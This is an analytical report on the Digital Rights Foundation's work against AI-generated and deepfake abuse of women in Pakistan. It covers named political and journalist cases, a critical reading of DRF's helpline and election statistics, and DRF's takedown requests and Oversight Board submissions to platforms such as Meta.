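# The Digital Rights Foundation's Work on AI-Generated and Deepfake Abuse of Pakistani Women

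## The organisation, the abuse and the cases of 2024

The Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) is a women-led non-profit in Lahore, Pakistan, that works on privacy, free expression and safety online. It began work in 2013, and its executive director is the lawyer Nighat Dad. A growing part of its work deals with fake pictures and videos, many made with AI, that show a real woman naked or merely in the arms of a man who is not her husband. Such fakes drew national attention around the February 2024 general election, when people used them against women politicians and journalists.

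Since 2016 DRF has run a free support line for people abused or attacked online, first as the Cyber Harassment Helpline and now as the Digital Security Helpline. It also employs researchers. *Gendered Online Hate in Pakistan* (Afzaal, Khan and colleagues, 2024) analyses 565 posts on X that one woman journalist received after she blamed a religious party for a fatal mob attack, and compares them with the replies to a male journalist who wrote about the same event. DRF also publishes statements by the Network of Women Journalists for Digital Rights, a group of reporters, anchors and editors. The signatories include Dad and other DRF staff. Before the election, more than 100 journalists and members of civil society signed the Network's six-point agenda on press freedom and journalists' safety, written for the parties to include in their manifestos.

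### The terms, on one photograph

DRF and the people it argues with use half a dozen overlapping terms, which an invented case can help to distinguish. A woman posts a photograph of herself at a cousin's wedding, fully clothed and standing alone. A man copies it and opens a fake profile in her name. He has not altered the photograph, but he is using it without her consent to harm her, so this counts as image-based abuse (IBA). DRF uses this broad term for using, making, editing or spreading any picture of someone without consent to harm them, whether or not it shows nudity.

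Next he runs the photograph through an app that turns it into a fake nude, which is called nudification. The result is a deepfake, meaning an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. When he sends it to her brother, it also becomes non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning intimate pictures, real or fake, shared without the consent of the person shown. If he instead sent her brother a real nude that she had once sent him, it would be NCII but not a deepfake.

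If a man uses an AI tool to make a picture of a woman in her wedding clothes with her arms around a colleague, the picture is a deepfake and a form of image-based abuse. Whether it is also non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) depends on what counts as intimate, and on an ordinary reading a clothed hug does not. Much of the Pakistani material is similarly abusive without clearly being NCII.

If supporters of a political party then post the hug with a remark about her morals, they are spreading gendered disinformation, which is false or misleading material that attacks women or gender minorities through sexual or moral stereotypes. This doesn't require AI. In the newspaper Dawn's *From fake profiles to deepfake porn* (2025), the television anchor Mona Alam said that in December 2024 people shared an old, unedited sexual video of somebody else under her name. The widest term is technology-facilitated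 gender-based violence (TFGBV), which is abuse aimed at people because of their gender and carried out with digital tools. It covers everything the man and the party supporters did to the woman in the photograph, and also abuse without pictures, such as publishing her address next to a threat.

Unlike the other terms here, "deepfake" describes a technique and does not imply a victim. The technique can be used without abusing the person it imitates. During the 2024 campaign, for example, the team of Imran Khan, the jailed former prime minister, used an AI tool to produce speeches in his voice, according to Arab News' *Deepfakes weaponized to target Pakistan’s women leaders* (2024), a report by the news agency AFP.

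### How a fake harms a woman

People in Pakistan commonly judge a woman's standing by her "honour", which Arab News describes as modesty and chastity. When a fake circulates, "the honor of the entire family is lost", said Sadaf Khan of the non-profit Media Matters for Democracy. So her relatives, who are best placed to protect her, also have their own interests at stake, and these may differ from hers.

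Doctored images can do harm before anyone else sees them. *Gendered Disinformation*, an article in DRF's magazine *Digital 50.50* (Khurshid, 2025), describes a husband who threatens to circulate doctored images of his wife so that she will stay in the marriage. A woman can face the same threat just for turning down a man's advances. This kind of blackmail once required a real intimate picture, or at least some skill at editing, but Dad told *Dawn* that "with just a photo and a free app, anyone can manufacture a scandal."

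A man who carries out the threat can choose who sees the material. Shukria Ismail, a young journalist from the conservative district of Kurram, told Dawn that a relative with a grudge targeted her in March 2024. She did not say that he used AI. A fake Facebook profile appeared with her picture and a sexually explicit image. Obscene messages then went to her relatives, to people who had old property disputes with her father and uncle, and to her brother's classmates. Ismail believes the aim was to drive her to suicide or provoke her family into killing her.

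Her family neither blamed nor abused her, but they forbade her to work, and nearly two years later she was still out of journalism. A fake can do this kind of harm even when the people closest to the victim are not deceived by it, as long as they fear what others will say. Fact-checkers cannot undo that harm by proving the picture false.

Many families are less kind. Khurshid writes that people typically blame the woman for having trusted a partner with private pictures, even though the pictures are often doctored. Women learn to keep quiet. A woman whom Dawn calls Ayesha endured obscene fake profiles for five years before she told her husband, who refused to go to the authorities for fear of making things worse. Women can also lose access to the internet. According to the same article, which draws on DRF's helpline report for 2024, 23 percent of women go online through someone else's phone.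 A relative who decides that the phone is the problem can cut off their access by keeping it.

At worst, a woman shown in a fake image may be killed. Arab News reports that hundreds of people are killed every year over supposed offences against honour, often by their own families. Khurshid cites a November 2023 Reuters report on a police investigation into the killing of a woman over a photograph on social media. This shows that the danger is real, but neither article gives figures for how often a fake image leads to a killing.

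A marketing professional in Karachi, whom Dawn calls "Maria", lost her engagement after a former boyfriend doctored photographs of the two of them hugging and sent them to her fiancé. The pictures contained no nudity, but Pakistani law punishes premarital sex and cohabitation, so a picture that hints at either implies something both shameful and criminal. Where unmarried people embrace in public without comment, a forger would need a much more explicit picture to ruin a woman.

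### Azma Bukhari's case

The case of Azma Bukhari, information minister of Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, has gone furthest in public. She belongs to the Pakistan Muslim League (Nawaz), or PML-N, the party of Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif. In late July 2024, accounts on X began posting what they called her leaked sex video. One post with two stills had 549,700 views when Geo Fact-Check, the verification desk of a Pakistani broadcaster, wrote about it. Another outlet, Soch Fact Check, counted more than 1,200 posts and 41,500 interactions in a week.

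Both outlets traced the footage, which showed another woman, to pornographic websites, and Geo found that it was three years old. Dawn's *Women in govt flay ‘deepfake’ targeting Punjab minister Azma Bokhari* reported that the fact-checking platform iVerify had called the clip a deepfake. Ministers used the same word while blaming Khan's party, the Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI). But Soch Fact Check concluded that "deepfake" was perhaps the wrong label, because in almost all the versions it found, the moving footage never showed the woman's face, and Bukhari's face appeared only in a still image pasted alongside. The clip is image-based abuse and NCII on DRF's definitions either way. But anyone measuring what AI has added to the problem should treat the case with caution, since the best-known deepfake case in the country may have involved only ordinary photo editing.

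Bukhari told AFP that she was "shattered" and went quiet for days. Then she posted the doctored and original screenshots side by side and went to the Lahore High Court. Chief Justice Aalia Neelum sent her to the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA), which investigated cybercrime at the time, according to Aaj News' *LHC orders Azma Bokhari to approach FIA over doctored video* (2024). In August, Neelum rejected the agency's report and asked whether this was the first case it had handled, Dawn reported.

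The criminal case continued after the court closed Bukhari's petition, a separate proceeding in which she complained that the authorities were doing nothing. Dawn (2025) reported that on 18 March 2025 a three-judge bench declared itself satisfied with a new FIA report and closed the petition. According to Dunya News' *LHC disposes of Azma's plea in fake video case*, the government's lawyer told the court that investigators had by then arrested two suspects and filed a charge sheet.

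In September 2025 the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA), which had taken over cybercrime from the FIA, arrested a PTI social media activist over the video. Her lawyer confirmed this in Dawn's *NCCIA arrests PTI activist Falak Javed in Azma Bokhari video case* (2025). The agency also wanted her in a separate case about alleged anti-state content, according to The Express Tribune's *Falak Javed arrested in sedition, fake video cases* (2025). An outsider can't easily tell how far the state was protecting a woman and how far it was pursuing an opponent. Dawn's *Lahore High Court grants bail to Falak Javed* (2026) reported that the High Court gave the activist and a co-suspect bail seven months after her arrest.

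By the autumn of 2026, Bukhari herself faced arrest. The trial court had summoned her for cross-examination on her statement and issued warrants when she did not appear. Her lawyers argued that a senior official could not safely attend and asked for a video link. At the start of November, the High Court suspended the order to appear, halted the warrants and told the trial court to continue with the other witnesses, according to Dunya News' *LHC suspends Azma Bokhari's appearance order, halts arrest warrants* (2026). More than two years after the video spread, the trial was still running, even though Bukhari was a provincial minister with counsel and the personal attention of a chief justice. She had told Dawn in December 2025 that nothing would change unless a court punished at least one perpetrator in a case like hers.

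### Meena Majeed and Maryam Nawaz

Two months after the Bukhari video, on 29 September 2024, an X user posted a clip in which Meena Majeed, a member of the provincial assembly of Balochistan, appeared to embrace the province's chief minister, Sarfraz Bugti. AI was certainly used this time. Soch Fact Check's *Balochistan Assembly* listing attributes the clip to Vidu, an AI video generator, and AFP also debunked it. One caption called the clip an insult to Baloch culture. AFP's later report on the fakes quotes Bukhari at length but includes no response from Majeed.

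Maryam Nawaz Sharif, the chief minister of Punjab and Bukhari's superior, has been targeted repeatedly. Arab News mentions doctored videos of her dancing with opposition leaders. In January 2025, critics attacked her for a real handshake with the visiting president of the United Arab Emirates, which an opposition party worker called a "hand hug". Fakes soon followed that showed her hugging him, and Khurshid reports that they went viral within minutes. Other fakes showed her with the army chief. Soch Fact Check debunked one of these videos after a reverse image search on its frames. It debunked another, in which she only laid her hand on his, partly because people in the background barely moved. Checks that rely on such visual errors work only as long as the software makes them.

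The FIA arrested people over fakes of Maryam Nawaz, the prime minister's niece. Khurshid doubts that it acts as quickly for women without such connections.

Soch Fact Check's list of debunked fakes includes women from the PML-N, the PTI and the Pakistan People's Party, so it would be wrong to attribute all this abuse to one party.

### Gharidah Farooqi and the Network's statement

Farooqi's experience gives some support to Khurshid's doubt. She is a television anchor who, according to Dad, faces more attacks than any other journalist. In Index on Censorship's *The journalists being threatened with artificial intelligence* (2024), she says the attacks began in 2014, when she was reporting on Khan's protest march to Islamabad and people posted morphed photographs of her with vulgar comments. She ignored the attacks for a long time, but later complained eight times by her count. The FIA acted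 only on the most recent complaint, in February 2024, after someone had published her home address and telephone number and she had begun to receive rape and death threats. It then got the posts deleted quickly.

The earliest pictures of Farooqi predate generative AI by years, so her story is mainly evidence of how old the abuse is. In the same article, Dad describes the new tools as "photoshopping in a more sophisticated manner", which fits that history. In Dad's view, the work is now faster and the result is harder to tell from an original.

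Digital Rights Foundation's *NWJDR condemns the use of technology-facilitated gender-based violence (TFGBV) and Generative AI* (2024), the Network's statement on generative AI, came out the same month. It responded to a campaign against another prominent woman journalist, which the Network blamed on supporters of the PML-N, the party whose own women would soon be targets. On several platforms, the Network found ordinary pictures of her used without consent, intimate images, and pictures doctored with generative AI. It called the AI images an alarming new form of TFGBV and asked the authorities to act on complaints. The signatories did not explain how they had distinguished AI-generated images from ordinary editing, an omission that matters after the Bukhari case.

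The statement also named one of its signatories, the journalist Benazir Shah, among those attacked for reporting on the election. In November 2025, people attacked her with deepfake videos that portrayed her as a dancer. A caption translated by Soch Fact Check alleged that the PTI was paying her. The federal information minister, Attaullah Tarar, condemned the fakes and promised action against those responsible. Shah declined to pursue a case because, according to the OECD's *Pakistani Journalist Benazir Shah Targeted by AI-Generated Deepfake Video* (2025), she was concerned about the misuse of Pakistan's cybercrime laws.

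## What DRF's helpline and election research show

The public knows about these women because they were already famous or because they talked to reporters. For everyone else, DRF's helpline log is the closest thing to a record. Journalists often quote its totals, which are easy to misread, so it helps to trace how a single complaint is counted.

### From a phone call to a number

DRF's figures include the woman whose wedding photograph a man has turned into a fake nude only if she or someone acting for her reports it to the helpline. She has to know that the helpline exists, which three-quarters of callers learn from social media. To call, she also needs a phone and enough privacy to use it between nine and five on a weekday. The *Digital Security Helpline Annual Report* (Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit, 2026) records 3,012 new cases in 2025, of which 2,696 came in by phone. DRF also takes complaints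 by email and social media chat, partly for people who cannot talk safely at home, but those channels brought in only 314. Relatives, friends and other go-betweens reported 491 of the cases.

DRF counts repeat calls about a case as follow-ups, so the 3,012 new cases recorded in 2025 do not include that year's 776 follow-ups. Staff sort each new case by broad type. They classed 2,586 as "cyber harassment", and most of the rest were general inquiries or other digital problems. Staff also attach narrower labels, such as fake profile or sextortion (blackmail with sexual pictures). A case can have several labels, and the 2025 cases had 4,555 in total, about one and a half each.

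Her case could reasonably carry four labels: generative AI, NCII, image-based abuse and, if the man wants something in return for keeping quiet, sextortion. A deepfake like hers always counts as image-based abuse, but Sarwar and colleagues give no rule for when a case must also get the AI label, and the helpline worker may have no way of knowing whether AI was used. A caller can often tell only that a picture is false, and she may never have seen it if the man has only threatened to send it. Even fact-checkers disagreed about the Bukhari footage, and a helpline worker has much less to go on.

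Many women never reach the helpline. Sarwar and colleagues cite figures from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, showing that 58 percent of Pakistani women own a mobile phone, against 93 percent of men, and that only 45 percent of women used mobile internet in 2024. In 2025, the helpline recorded 2,095 cases from Punjab and 93 from Balochistan. DRF attributes the gap partly to Punjab's larger population and partly to the obstacles that keep women in remote provinces from seeking help, so the low count from Balochistan is not evidence that women there suffer little abuse.

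DRF's total counts reports to one helpline, so it can change for reasons unrelated to how much abuse there is. Other helplines, run by the government and by charities, referred about 15 percent of the 2025 callers. If one of them stopped referring callers, DRF's total would drop even if the amount of abuse stayed the same. Publicity for the helpline could also raise the total without any increase in abuse.

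The total also includes many men. In 2025 the callers' cases concerned 1,709 women, 22 trans women, 1,279 men, one trans man and one non-binary person. The men's most common complaint was financial fraud, with 469 cases against 203 for women and trans women. DRF blurs this in its publicity. It titled an announcement about the helpline's first eight years *Over 20,000 cases of Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence*, and its case study *Violation Even After Death* (2026) describes all 2,586 cyber harassment cases of 2025 as relating to gender-based violence. That can't be right on DRF's own numbers. The helpline logged 672 fraud complaints, and only 426 cases fell outside the cyber harassment type, so at least 246 fraud complaints must be inside it. Most of the fraud complaints came from men, and financial fraud against men is not usually gender-based violence.

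### Three years of totals

The helpline received 2,473 complaints in 2023, according to Dawn's *Report notes use of AI for violence against women* (2024). Digital Rights Foundation's *Digital Security Helpline 2024* gives 3,171 for 2024, an increase of 28 percent. The total fell by 5 percent to 3,012 in 2025.

DRF nonetheless described "a sustained surge in cyber harassment" when it released the 2025 figures in *Rise in Cases Involving Minors Flags Urgent Child Online Safety Crisis* (2026). "Sustained" is defensible, since the total stayed well above that of 2023. But only some groups of cases surged in 2025, notably those involving minors, which rose from 124 to 159.

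The helpline's monthly caseload was almost the same in 2025 as in the last eight months of 2024. It received 2,029 cases from May to December 2024, about 254 a month, and 3,012 in all of 2025, about 251 a month. Treating the first total as a full-year figure produces a false increase of almost half. If DRF counted cases the same way throughout, the other 1,142 cases of 2024 came in the first four months, at about 286 a month. The May to December total would then leave out the busiest part of the year, which included the election. The report with the 2,029 figure also gives a combined total of 514 cases of image-based abuse and deepfakes. That total is not a count of deepfakes, because it includes an unknown number of cases involving ordinary photographs.

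### The count of AI cases

For 2025, Sarwar and colleagues do separate AI from the rest. These are the labels closest to the subject, with DRF's breakdown by gender:

| Label, 2025 | All cases | Women and trans women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI or deepfake | 32 | 30 | 2 |
| Image-based abuse | 361 | 295 | 60 |
| NCII | 150 | 129 | 20 |
| Sextortion | 293 | 260 | 33 |

A case can appear in several rows, so adding the rows together would count some cases more than once. In two rows, the gender breakdown falls a few cases short of the total. About one case in 94 had the AI label, and image-based abuse was eleven times as common. Women and trans women make up most of the cases in every row, and their share is highest in the first. That row has so few cases that two or three more male callers would noticeably change the proportion.

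For an organisation that warns so often about AI, 32 is a small number, though it is probably too low because AI is hard for callers and helpline workers to recognise. Even so, most of the image-based abuse reported to DRF does not seem to require AI. Sarwar and colleagues describe how posting ordinary photographs with suggestive captions, emojis or music is enough to damage a woman's reputation. One woman in Lahore, who did not mention any faked pictures, told DRF that strangers began to call her after a former partner put her personal pictures on TikTok with defamatory captions and published her telephone number.

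The label doesn't separate sexual deepfakes from others, such as a faked hug. The claim that 98 percent of all deepfake videos are pornographic, which writers often use to fill this kind of gap, is of little help here. The figure measures a share of videos, not the number of women affected, and it leaves out still pictures. It also depends on where the videos were counted, because a search that relies heavily on pornographic sites will find a higher share of pornography. And a count that sorts videos into pornographic and harmless would class the faked clip of Meena Majeed embracing a chief minister as harmless.

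Sarwar and colleagues report that DRF recorded more AI cases in 2024 than in 2025, but they don't give the 2024 number, so a reader can't tell how large the fall was. With numbers this small, it may be due to chance. Counts of rare events vary from year to year by about their square root, which for 32 is between five and six, and the difference between two such counts varies more. A hypothetical fall from 45 to 32 could easily be chance.

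The helpline report warns that the fall in AI cases "does not necessarily indicate that such harms are diminishing". Nighat Dad goes further. "We are entering a phase where AI is scaling harm at speed," she said in the release DRF published with the same figures in April 2026. She supported this with two numbers. The first is that nearly one in four women globally already experience AI-enabled abuse. The helpline report takes that figure from a UN Women study of violence against women in the public sphere, so it should not be applied to women in general. The second is a 28 percent rise in cases involving minors, which covers complaints of every kind. DRF's examples of its youngest cases are fake profiles and stolen family photographs, with no mention of AI. Dad did not cite the fall in the helpline's own AI cases, the one figure that bears directly on her claim.

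Four months earlier she had told Dawn that the helpline was seeing a steady rise in deepfake pornography, doctored images, voice manipulation and AI impersonation, mostly against women in public life. This is hard to reconcile with the annual report. She may have been thinking of a longer period, or counting doctored images that her staff file under image-based abuse. Cases from public figures could also have risen while those from private women fell by more. But if the cases were labelled correctly, the helpline received at most 32 AI cases in total in 2025.

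To explain the fall, Sarwar and colleagues at DRF suggest that fewer people may be aiming AI abuse at private individuals, while more may be using it opportunistically in the flood of posts that follows a news event. The only evidence for the first change is the fall itself, which has other possible causes. The election made 2024 an unusual year, so some decline was likely afterwards. As the fakes improve, callers and staff may also fail to recognise more of them, and women who expect no help may stop calling. The second change is based on what DRF's researchers have found by looking at social media themselves, beginning with the election.

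### The election posts

In DRF's account, generative AI was used against women in public life first and against the helpline's callers later. Its review of 2023, as Dawn reported, noted AI content targeting women in the public sphere as the election approached. Its review of 2024 described a surge of AI images of women politicians and journalists around the February vote. This may only be the order in which DRF noticed the abuse. Anyone can see what people post about a chief minister, but DRF learns of a fake of a student or a clerk only if she or someone close to her calls, so private women could have been targeted earlier without appearing in its records.

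Before the vote, the Digital Rights Foundation set up an Election Desk to collect hate speech, gender-based abuse and disinformation, including gendered disinformation and disinformation made with AI. Its election study, "Platforms at the Polls", came out in December 2024 and covers TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X from November 2023 to March 2024. *DRF's report records rampant harmful content spread on platforms* (Digital Rights Foundation, 2024) summarises the study.

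DRF analysed 225 posts and classed 163 of them, or 72 percent, as gendered disinformation. Of these, 76 targeted the PML-N, mainly Maryam Nawaz, 61 targeted the PTI, and 19 targeted the Pakistan People's Party. At least 47 posts attacked journalists covering the election with gendered insults and threats of physical assault. Another 13 targeted transgender people and ethnic and indigenous communities. The groups evidently overlap, since their counts add up to more than 163.

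The 72 percent describes only the posts that DRF gathered, not the campaign as a whole. If the Election Desk supplied them, they were in the set because they looked harmful, and a team searching for gendered disinformation will find a lot of it. The summary omits how the researchers chose the posts and who coded them, so the party figures need the same care. The counts of 76 for the PML-N and 61 for the PTI do not establish that people attacked the PML-N's women more, particularly when so many of the 76 concerned one very prominent politician. The set does show that women on rival sides were targets, which agrees with the fakes that Soch Fact Check has debunked.

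It is unclear how much of this involved AI. DRF describes a rise in deepfake visuals against women politicians and journalists, but the summary gives no count of them. It lists generative AI as one of five categories, along with hate speech, fake news and two others, that share the 62 posts not classed as gendered disinformation. An AI-faked embrace between a woman politician and a rival would fit both generative AI and gendered disinformation. If the coders gave each post only one category, they might have counted such a fake among the 163 gendered disinformation posts and left it out of any AI total. At most 62 posts were therefore filed under generative AI, but more may have been made with it.

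DRF found the platforms' written policies comprehensive but their preparation for elections in Pakistan and its neighbours insufficient. Digital Rights Foundation's *DRF highlights disinformation on platforms during 2024 elections in new report* (2024) concludes that they failed to enforce their rules adequately. Neither announcement gives the numbers needed to judge that conclusion: how many of the 225 posts broke a rule, how many of those were reported, and how many the companies then left up.

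The study also found that parties spent 54 million rupees, about 190,000 dollars, on Facebook and Instagram advertising, and that the PTI accounted for nearly half of it. Only Meta, which owns both platforms, disclosed such spending. These figures are relevant to transparency, and DRF does not connect them to the abusive posts. In March 2025, DRF published a separate study of the sexual and moral attacks, *Gendered Disinformation During Elections in Pakistan*.

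### Victims who cannot call

Since the election, DRF's researchers have kept finding AI material about women around other events. Digital Rights Foundation's *DRF Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists gendered disinformation during that year's fighting between India and Pakistan among the subjects DRF studied, along with AI-generated misinformation during the September 2025 floods. False images and videos of the floods threatened relief work and served as political propaganda. Some sexualised women flood victims, and Sarwar and colleagues describe these as among the most concerning content DRF identified, though they don't report how many there were.

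An image like that may show no real person. If so, it isn't a deepfake of anybody, and no individual woman can complain about it, though it still invites people to see women in distress as sexual objects. Deepfakes can also depict women who have died and so can't complain. After a 17-year-old content creator was murdered in 2025, social media users made deepfakes in which she appeared to absolve the suspect, according to the Digital Rights Foundation. Her relatives could in principle have called the helpline, but a system that relies on complaints can easily miss this sort of abuse. To that extent, DRF is right that its AI count can fall while the use of AI against women grows.

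The case studies show that such abuse happened, but DRF has no comparable figures from earlier years to show whether it grew. The most recent case study, from September 2026, comes closest to measuring volume. After the rape and murder of a seven-year-old girl that June, DRF examined more than 60 posts and comments on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. It found over 20 TikTok accounts devoted to the case that were posting AI-generated videos of it. Some accounts were new, while others had previously posted other AI-generated content. DRF believes that people who make such content want engagement, money or sexual gratification. Unlike a jealous former partner, they don't need a grudge against the victim and can use any story that people are already searching for.

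The Digital Rights Foundation's newsletter *DRF on Safer Online Spaces and Stronger Communities* (2026) reports that more than 20 TikTok accounts posted four to five fabricated videos a day about one dead child. Neither the newsletter nor the case study makes clear whether that figure is for each account, which would mean at least 80 to 100 videos a day, or for all the accounts together. The higher total would be much stronger evidence that AI is scaling harm at speed.

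## What DRF asks of platforms

A helpline worker can advise a woman whose photograph has been turned into a fake nude, but only the company hosting the image can take it down. DRF therefore asks companies to remove specific posts and argues with them about the rules they apply when they refuse.

### From her report to DRF's

The woman first reports the post through the app's own menu. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can automatically close her report if nobody reviews it within 48 hours and Meta's software finds no high likelihood of a violation, unless the report concerns child sexual abuse material. Meta explained this to the Oversight Board, which it funds and which independently reviews its content decisions. The Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a fake nude on Instagram for which Meta closed the report and then the appeal this way.

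If a woman's report to a platform fails, DRF can send its own. Several platforms recognise DRF as a trusted partner, an outside organisation that can report harmful content through a priority channel. Its staff can add evidence that her earlier reports failed and describe the danger she faces offline. The platform may then remove all of the content, remove some of it, refuse, or leave the matter unresolved. If it refuses, DRF can write again with more context, including any Pakistani law that the post breaks.

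Images may resurface even after a successful removal request. One woman journalist told DRF that fake accounts using her name and photographs first appeared in 2021. DRF helped her get content removed, but her old pictures resurfaced in 2023, 2024 and 2025. She now avoids searching for her image because she is afraid of what she might find.

If a man sends a fake nude of a woman directly to her brother on WhatsApp, there is no public post to report. WhatsApp was involved in 1,012 of the helpline's 2025 cases, about a third of the total and more than any other channel. Its "view once" setting, which makes a picture disappear after the recipient has opened it, can also leave the woman without proof.

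### What happened to 221 requests

DRF sent platforms 221 requests in 2025, about one for every fourteen new helpline cases. Meta's platforms received 133 of them. Sarwar and colleagues give these response times, in days:

| Platform | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| TikTok | 1.6 | 1 |
| X | 2 | 2 |
| YouTube | 2.4 | 3 |
| Facebook | 5.4 | 3 |
| Instagram | 6.1 | 3 |

The figures cover all the content DRF raised, not only AI fakes. They include bullying, defamation, impersonation and requests to restore accounts, which involve no takedown, so they don't show how fast Instagram removes deepfakes. WhatsApp's good result appears to rest on only about four requests.

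DRF reports median waits because platforms usually measure their service to trusted partners that way, but it warns that medians don't show the worst cases, some of which took 28 to 90 days or longer. A median is the middle value, so it stays the same whether the slowest case took 10 days or 90. One 90-day wait does raise the average, but only by a day and a half among the roughly 60 requests to Facebook in DRF's chart. DRF could make its point better by publishing how many requests were still open after two days, a week and a month.

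Facebook and Instagram took a median of three days to respond to DRF, longer than some recent laws allow for removing NCII. The United States gives platforms 48 hours after notice, and India gives them 24 hours after a complaint. The comparison is rough because DRF made a mix of requests.

YouTube answered fairly quickly but often refused. Sarwar and colleagues say it rejected a high proportion of requests that were in line with its own policies. After repeated follow-ups, it typically sent a standard reply that the content did not violate its guidelines, without explaining how it had weighed the local context. DRF doesn't describe the rejected posts, so an outsider can't judge whether YouTube or DRF read the policy correctly.

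### Benazir Shah's video on X

Benazir Shah, the editor of Geo Fact Check, had more public attention than most of DRF's callers when she complained on 16 November 2025 about a deepfake of herself. Dawn's *Info minister takes notice of ‘fake’ video of journalist Benazir Shah* reports that an account called PakVocals had posted it on X as a "leaked video" of her dancing in a London club. Shah pointed out that the information minister, Attaullah Tarar, followed the account. Soch Fact Check found another such clip, shared on 8 November.

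Asia News Network's *AI deepfakes* describes how a journalist easily exposed the fake by running screenshots through a free image search. The original clip showed an Indian actress in the same clothes and lighting, and only the face had been changed. PakVocals apologised, citing a religious fear of slander.

Shah chose not to bring a criminal case, Geo News reported in *Tarar takes notice of fake video targeting journalist Benazir Shah*, so X's own rules were her main remedy. Sajjad (2025) wrote in *Undress, Redress, Oppress*, an essay in DRF's magazine, that the video was still on X on 1 December, although people had reported it for targeted harassment. It is unclear whether X has removed it since.

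X allows AI-generated content but has broad rules against impersonation and fake personas, which Sajjad says it enforces inconsistently. Shah's case may also show a gap in such rules. PakVocals posted a false video of her under its own name rather than pretending to be her, and a rule aimed at fake accounts can easily fail to cover that.

### The 2024 case: two fake nudes

DRF has also tried to change Meta's rules by commenting on two sets of Oversight Board cases. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations.

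The first set concerned AI-generated nudes of two public figures, one Indian and one American. Meta had left the Indian image on Instagram and removed the American one from Facebook. In April 2024, DRF researchers Afzaal and Tariq (2024) argued in *Digital Rights Foundation Public Comment on Oversight Board Cases* that the women's ethnicity and origin might explain the difference. They asked Meta for an explicit public rule on deepfakes, equal protection for public figures and private individuals, better detection, and a faster channel for trusted partners. They also questioned Meta's ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop", asking in effect whether an AI nude would be acceptable if nobody found it derogatory.

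In one Pakistani example, users got around a nudity rule by posting deepfakes of two women public figures with stickers and emojis over the nudity. Commenters offered or requested links to the uncovered versions. A moderator who looked only at the picture would find little to remove.

The Board ruled in July 2024 that both images broke Meta's rules. Its explanation for the unequal treatment is less direct than DRF's. Meta had removed the American image automatically because a digital fingerprint of an identical picture was in its bank of banned images. Meta had added that fingerprint partly because the press had reported that the image was spreading. The press had not reported on the Indian image, and Meta added it to the bank only after the Board asked why it was missing. So ethnicity need not have played a direct part. But a system that relies on press coverage favours women the press writes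 about, and it protects a student in Lahore less than either of these two women.

The Board cited DRF's point that a bank of known images is of limited use when people can so easily generate new ones. It then made four recommendations:

- Move the "photoshop" ban into the policy on adult sexual exploitation, which already covered NCII.
- Replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual".
- Replace "photoshop" with a broader term.
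- Treat signs that AI made or altered a sexual image as a signal that the person shown did not consent.

Meta has done little of this. CBS News reported that Meta's early response was to implement one recommendation, assess the other three, and rule out the word "non-consensual" for now. In October 2025 it added AI-generated imagery to its NCII rule. Meta says this carries out the first recommendation, while the Board calls the recommendation "reframed". Nearly two years after the ruling, Meta was still working on a replacement for "photoshop" and did not treat the use of AI as a signal of non-consent.

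The NCII rule also seems to have become narrower in one respect. The Board's 2024 decision quotes it as covering imagery that is non-commercial "or" produced in a private setting, while the 2026 decision quotes the same line with "and".

### The 2026 case: a woman nobody had heard of

The second case concerned an eight-second Instagram video from September 2025. A user told the Board that it was AI-generated and impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account. The woman in the video wore a tight dress, and her underwear showed in a few frames. Meta's software flagged the post the next day and two users reported it, but no human reviewed it until the Board took up the case. Meta then found no violation and limited the video to adults.

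Digital Rights Foundation's *Board to Address Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation*, submitted in February 2026, argues that Meta judged the video by the wrong standard. It made no difference whether the viewers were over 18, because the harm came from the lack of consent and the damage to the woman's reputation, including among adult relatives and neighbours. DRF wanted Meta to presume that a private person had not consented when there were credible signs of impersonation or AI manipulation. It also asked for quick human review, a halt to distribution in the meantime, digital fingerprints to block new uploads, and a separate reporting category for AI sexualised impersonation.

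The Oversight Board decided the case on 23 June 2026 and ordered Meta to remove the video. Its decision, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, quotes DRF's warning that age limits "can become a de facto dismissal" of the complaint. The decision treats AI impersonation as non-consensual by default and recommends that Meta list sexualised impersonation of real people as a signal of non-consent. It also recommends the separate reporting category. WITNESS, an international human rights organisation, had asked for the same category in its comment, so DRF can't take sole credit for it.

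DRF also recommends that platforms let users designate trusted friends or relatives to report such imagery for them. This could help a woman who has closed her account, but it may work poorly for many of DRF's callers. Most women who call the helpline want no family involvement, and some may have no friend they would dare to tell.

Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), last updated on 22 September, marks all three new recommendations as "assessing feasibility", although Meta also says it does not believe the signal proposed in the first is operationally feasible. It argues that people sometimes willingly share AI images of themselves, and that removing those images would be disproportionate. Meta also worries that, without a reliable way to verify designated friends, people could make false claims about pictures that someone had chosen to share.

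### Nighat Dad's seat on the Board

DRF's executive director, Nighat Dad, is a member of the Oversight Board, which received both of DRF's submissions. The Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* still listed her in December 2026. DRF does not mention her membership in either submission.

The Board's rules permit the overlap. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a member who works for an advocacy organisation that regularly comments on Meta's policies must disclose the job and recuse herself "when appropriate" from matters that relate to the organisation's interests or positions. Panels of five draft the decisions and a majority of the full Board approves them. The Board generally does not name members who sit out a case, so an outsider can't tell whether Dad took part in either case. There is no evidence that she broke a rule, but readers should know about her seat when DRF cites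 the Board's agreement as support for its views.

### Should the rules depend on nudity?

Meta's answers in the 2026 case show that consent already matters under its rules, though the outcome oddly depends on who complains. Meta would have removed the eight-second video as NCII if the woman had reported it herself, but the same video counted as acceptable adult content when someone else did.

DRF wants the rules to go further and cover pictures that are merely suggestive, but the Board's ruling does not extend that far. One of the three conditions in Meta's NCII rule is that the person is nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity, or in a sexually suggestive pose. The Board found the woman in the video "near nude", but the faked clip of Meena Majeed and a chief minister shows two clothed people hugging. That clip would fail the condition even if Meta accepted every signal of non-consent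 that the Board has proposed. Meta's separate rule against unwanted manipulated images also covers non-sexual ones, but it applies only when the person shown reports the image herself.

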